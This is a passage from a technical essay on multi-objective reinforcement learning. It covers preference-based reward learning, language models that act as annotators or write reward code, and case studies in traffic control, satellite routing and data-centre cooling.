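Under the middle policy, each group loses 0.8 points compared with its favourite, while under either extreme the other group loses 3.6. Many people would accept the middle policy, and they could agree on it without agreeing on weights. But someone has to decide which groups take part and whether they count equally. People may also exaggerate their preferences. Shabadi and Mallik had to charge for bids to stop their policies from exaggerating, and people who state preferences usually face no such charge.

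### What the flexibility costs

Keeping the goals separate takes more computation, but often not enough to be a problem. Samin and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per decision for Pri-AwaRE and 1 second for RE-STORM, a difference that hardly matters when the networks make a decision every 15 minutes or every hour. The number of goals matters more, because their model has a state for each combination of satisfied and violated goals. Three goals need eight states, and ten would need 1,024.

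Learning on a live system is the larger problem. If each of the five rounds in the speed and content example took 20,000 decisions at one a minute, finding the three policies would take 69 days. For some of that time, the site would run with priorities its owner doesn't hold, such as ignoring speed. A policy with adjustable weights has the same problem, because training it also involves weights the owner may never use. Most developers would have to train in a simulator and accept its errors.

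Separate learners can avoid some of this, since one action produces a reward for every goal and all the learners can train on it. But in W-learning, each learner's Q-values are calculated as if the system will follow that learner's suggestions from the next step onwards. The revenue learner might give a new server a high value because the estimate includes revenue from raising the dimmer afterwards, even if the satisfaction learner will keep the dimmer down. This makes the Q-values, and any decisions based on them, too optimistic.

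The extra work seems worthwhile if priorities change more often than the system can relearn, for instance every evening. If the owner changes them only once or twice a year, it is simpler to keep a single weighted reward but store the score for each goal separately with every past experience. When the weights change, the developers can recalculate the rewards for the stored experiences and retrain the learner on them without involving users. This works less well if the old policy rarely did what the new priorities require. If the dimmer has been at 0 for months, the records contain almost nothing about how the site performs with it at 1, and the learner will have to find out on live traffic.

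## Learning the reward from comparisons and language models

Retraining on stored experiences with new weights still requires someone to know the weights. Many owners can't state them, but they can compare two records of what their site did and say which they prefer. The owner who ranked Add above Dim and Dim above Wait did this without seeing a formula. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* fits a reward function to many such comparisons. The learner then maximises that function in the usual way.

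### How comparisons become a reward

The reward function is now a neural network, the *reward model*, which predicts a reward for each interval. Adding up the predictions over a short stretch of operation, called a *segment*, gives the segment's score R. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first segment:

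P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)/β))

The constant β describes how noisy the answers are. With a small β, even a slight difference in score almost always settles the choice.

Suppose the reward model currently gives Dim a score of 1.2 and Add a score of 0.4, with β = 1. It then predicts that the owner will prefer Dim with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. The owner picks Add. Training makes the observed answer more probable, so it raises Add's score and lowers Dim's, each in proportion to the 0.69 that the model had wrongly put on Dim. With a step size of 0.5, both scores move by 0.345, to 0.745 for Add and 0.855 for Dim, and the predicted probability of Dim falls to 0.53. If the owner had picked Dim, as the model expected, the scores would have moved by only 0.155. (Real training changes the network's parameters, so the scores of similar segments move too.)

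The fitted gap between two scores depends on how often owners' answers disagree. If owners prefer Add in 75% of similar cases, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they always prefer it, the answers show that the gap is large but not how large. Comparisons between closely matched options are therefore the most useful for learning how much latency a recommendation is worth.

### A language model as traffic supervisor

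A learner may need thousands of comparisons. At ten seconds each, 20,000 would take a person 56 hours, so researchers have started to have language models make them instead. Zhao and colleagues tried this on a traffic signal with several goals.

They simulated a single four-way junction. Each approach has one lane for left turns and one for everything else. In the first scenario, 200 vehicles an hour arrive on each north-south lane and 600 on each east-west lane. Every five seconds, the controller chooses which of four movements gets a green light, using the current phase and the density and queue on each lane. The learning works like this:

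1. The controller trains briefly on an arbitrary stand-in reward, to produce some traffic to compare.
2. Every 5,000 steps, or about seven hours of traffic, the software draws 5,120 random pairs of segments. It keeps the 1,024 on which three reward models disagree most.
3. A template turns each segment into sentences that give the queues, the number of vehicles that passed and the grams of carbon emitted.
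4. The prompt tells a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it is a traffic-flow supervisor, and states the objectives and the overall goal. The model assesses each segment separately and then compares them. It answers 1 or 2 for the better segment, or 0 if it is unsure or sees no difference.
5. The software discards the zeros, retrains the reward models, and recalculates the reward of every stored experience.

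The recalculation avoids the mixture of old and new rewards that a moving range causes.

In the first scenario, the written goal was to "improve environmental impact while preserving or only marginally reducing throughput". Zhao and colleagues compared the preference learner, which was trained on the language model's answers, with learners that pursued throughput alone, emissions alone, or a weighted sum. The preference learner did better than both single-goal learners but worse than the weighted-sum learner. Throughput was similar for those two, but traffic emitted about 65 grams of carbon a second under the preference learner and about 60 under the weighted sum, a difference of 8%. The preference learner also learned more slowly for the first 20,000 steps, which would be 28 hours at a real junction.

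Zhao and colleagues gave the weighted sum an advantage by training it with nine different weights and picking the best after watching the simulated traffic. They estimate that the language model's answers cost $0.10 to $0.20 per run. Their token count implies 50 to 100 tokens per comparison, fewer than it takes to describe one segment, so the true cost is probably higher, though even ten times as much would be cheap compared with an engineer's time.

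The second scenario tested whether the wording of the instruction matters. Traffic was equal in all directions, and only the instruction changed. With an instruction to balance traffic, the two roads had almost equal throughput. With an instruction to prioritise north-south traffic because of buses, that road's share rose to 58%. With an instruction to ensure high north-south throughput because there might be emergency vehicles, it rose to 77%.

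This is good evidence that wording can steer a learned policy in the intended direction. But the trade-off is harsh for east-west traffic. Each road brings 1,400 vehicles an hour, so if 77% of the vehicles that get through are north-south, at most 418 an hour can get through east-west, or 30% of those that arrive. The controller's measurements don't include vehicle types, so it can't wait for an ambulance before favouring one road, and east-west drivers would queue all day in case one came. Even the instruction about buses leaves at least 28% of east-west traffic unserved.

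The experiment simulated a single junction, which is enough to show that the method can work and that it responds to instructions. It did not test what happens when one junction's queue blocks the next or when sensors fail, or whether a city's residents would have given the same answers as the language model.

#### The answers that the software throws away

On average, 44% of the language model's answers were zeros, so the reward model learned nothing from them. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue that some of these answers are informative. A person may decline to choose because two segments are equally good, or because one is better on speed and the other on emissions. The second case, which they call *incomparability*, shows where the goals conflict.

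A proposed version of the Bradley-Terry model allows four possible answers and gives each goal a separate score. The probability of "incomparable" rises as the score difference between two segments varies more from goal to goal. Suppose the first segment is 2 points better on speed and 2 points worse on emissions. An ordinary model that adds the scores predicts a 50–50 choice because the differences cancel. With one plausible setting of its constants, the new model gives "incomparable" a probability of 82%. If the first segment is 2 points better on both goals, the new model gives a clear preference for it a probability of 73%.

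This approach makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the basic properties they require makes the training error convex in the score differences, so training may settle on a poor solution. The approach also produces a set of trade-offs rather than a single reward, and someone still has to choose one.

### Language models that write the formula

The other approach keeps the formula but lets a language model write it as program code. The best-known system is Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023). A language model reads a simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions. The software trains a policy with each, and the model revises the most successful one using training statistics. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. *Tutorial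 on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) lists two drawbacks, the heavy computation and the need for source code.

Eureka also needs people to supply the metric for picking the most successful reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, an attempt to remove this requirement. LEARN-Opt starts from a written description of the system and the task. A language model writes eight reward functions per round for five rounds. Three "analysers", also written by the model, each apply their own metric to the trained policies and vote for the best.

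Cardenoso and Caarls ran the whole process ten times on each of five simulated tasks. They then retrained a policy with each final reward, using four random seeds that had played no part in the search:

| Task and measure | Original reward | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run | Average run with a human metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 | 6.88 |
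| Hover at a point (distance, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged robot (speed) | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid robot (speed) | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 4.53 |
| Open a cabinet (share of time open) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The average run did worse than the original reward on all five tasks, while the best run did better on four. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that developers have to run the search many times. Someone then has to identify the best run, and in this experiment the researchers did so with metrics they had written themselves. LEARN-Opt does not need a human-written metric within a run, but a single run usually fails. The best-run results are also somewhat inflated, because the table reports the same scores that the researchers used to pick the best run.

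Ten runs of five rounds, with eight candidates per round, require training 400 policies. If each policy took 20,000 decisions at one a minute, training on a live website would take about 15 years. At SWIM's speed, the simulation alone would take one laptop about 26 days.

#### Searching with fewer trials and judging by eye

More recent systems try to waste fewer of these trials. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) introduces ARBO, in which a language-model agent can look up every earlier candidate reward function, including the failures, before writing the next batch. The agent can't run or alter the scoring. With up to 128 candidates per task, ARBO averaged a 92% success rate on ten robot-hand tasks, compared with 79% for Eureka.

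Two of ARBO's test domains are close to self-adaptive software. On four simulated road networks, ARBO and five rival methods reached nearly the same average delay. On a simulated power grid, where the controller switches lines and redirects power to avoid blackouts, ARBO's controller completed the most four-week scenarios, and four of the five rivals completed none. Li and colleagues suggest that the results differ because traffic produces a delay figure at every step, while the grid's score depends on whether it keeps running for weeks. A careful search may therefore add little for a website that measures latency every minute, and more for goals such as a monthly error budget. The search also needs a capable model, since a weaker one brought almost no gain.

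*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) combines written code with comparisons. It trains ten policies, one for each of ten generated rewards. A model that can interpret images then compares recordings of the policies in pairs and picks the better policy in each pair, without being given the goal or the success rate. In a check on one game, it picked the policy with the higher success rate in 169 of 180 comparisons (94%).

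The results are impressive, but the tests were three grid games and a robot arm that presses buttons. Almost anyone can recognize progress in such tasks, such as opening a locked door in a game. A recording of the SWIM site wouldn't show whether switching off recommendations was a success, because that depends on what the owner wants.

### Satellites and data centres

Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026), in *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, used language models to write rewards for routing data through 140 simulated satellites. The search stopped as soon as a candidate delivered more data per second than a reward written by experts, which happened by the third attempt. They then trained new learners with the winning rewards and tested them, without further learning, on moving satellites:

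| Who wrote the reward | Data delivered (Mbps) | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1,452 ± 132 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 ± 133 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,324 ± 237 | 88.4 |

Both generated rewards beat the experts' reward during the search but delivered less data in the final test, by 3% and 9%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so Claude's reward was probably about as good as the experts'. A search that stops at the first candidate to win a short trial tends to select lucky candidates. The target also came from the experts' reward, so this search would have had no stopping point without the work it was supposed to replace.

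*DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) designs rewards for data-centre cooling from an operator's one-sentence request, such as to minimise cooling power while keeping a hall at the right temperature. A language model writes reward code with the temperature limit as an adjustable parameter. The software tests each candidate reward with the fewest and most servers and the lowest and highest temperature limits. A second network then learns to produce a policy for any limit in between, an approach similar to using a policy with adjustable weights.

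In a 40-day simulation, the operator changed the temperature limit on day 14 and added servers on day 28. DCoPilot's average violation stayed below 0.1 °C, while a system that had to retrain after each change exceeded the limit by up to 4 °C. This helps owners who change their limits often, but only within the range covered in training.

By contrast, people wrote the reward for the autoscaler SAIR. When Su and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the extra guiding rewards hurt performance the most.

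### Where the trade-off goes

These methods reduce the work of writing and tuning formulas, but some reward engineering remains, because somebody or something still has to decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for another.

Part of that decision moves into the prompt. In the traffic study, "prioritise" turned out to mean 58% and "ensure" 77%, though nobody chose either number. "Only marginally reducing throughput" could mean 1% or 10%. Developers also still have to choose the proxies, because they decide what the descriptions mention. The language model received figures for carbon and vehicles but none for pedestrians, so it couldn't take pedestrians' waiting time into account whatever the prompt said.

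The annotator, whether a person or a language model, decides whatever the prompt doesn't specify. Zhao and colleagues point out that when goals conflict, the annotator's answers depend on implicit weights on those goals, which differ between annotators and over time. Replacing the language model with a newer one could therefore change a site's priorities without anyone editing the prompt.

When reward functions are generated as code, the choice among them depends largely on the metric used to compare them. A prompt in *RF-Agent* (2026), one of ARBO's rivals, includes the instruction that the new reward function "should have a higher task score", so anything missing from that score does not affect the selection. The choice of metric can reverse a result. In one of DCoPilot's tests, a language model that controlled the cooling directly would have won on energy use alone. It used slightly less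 energy than DCoPilot, but it exceeded the temperature limit by an average of 5.9 °C, compared with 0.01 °C for DCoPilot.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that generated reward code compile, run and reflect the original intent. Software can check the first two automatically. To check the third, developers need the same tests as for a handwritten formula, such as ranking a few trajectories. These tests are easier with code than with a reward model because code has readable parts. *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves rewards for robot navigation, uses code partly for this reason.

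### Are words easier to inspect than weights?

Supporters can reply that the trade-off is easier to challenge when it is written in words. A shop owner can read "keep pages fast, and show recommendations when there is capacity to spare" and object to it, but few owners could do the same with SWIM's weights of 4, 2 and 1.

Bare weights are hard to judge, but anyone who knows the units can convert them into an exchange rate. Taken at face value, the best weights in the traffic study, 0.7 for vehicles and 0.3 for grams of carbon per second, make one more vehicle in a five-second step worth about 12 grams of carbon. Nobody can work out such a figure from the prompt, so an owner may approve the intention it describes with a quite different exchange rate in mind from the one the language model applies.

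Developers can measure the language model's exchange rate between vehicles and carbon before any training. They could ask the model to choose between two traffic descriptions that are identical except that the second has one more vehicle and slightly more carbon, then raise the carbon until the choice changes. If it changes at 60 extra grams, one vehicle is worth about 60 grams in that situation. Repeating this with a reworded prompt or another language model would show how stable the rate is, and the owner could answer the same questions for comparison.

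A study with stakeholders could tell us more. Some would read the prompt, others would see a short table of exchange rates, and all would predict which of two actions the trained system would take in various situations. The researchers would also train systems on several paraphrases of the prompt. The case for words would be strong if the prompt's readers predicted better and paraphrasing changed the system's behaviour much less than a real change of priorities did. If the table led to better predictions, or if replacing "prioritise" with "favour" redirected a fifth of the traffic, owners would do better to describe what they want in words but approve it as a table of exchange rates.
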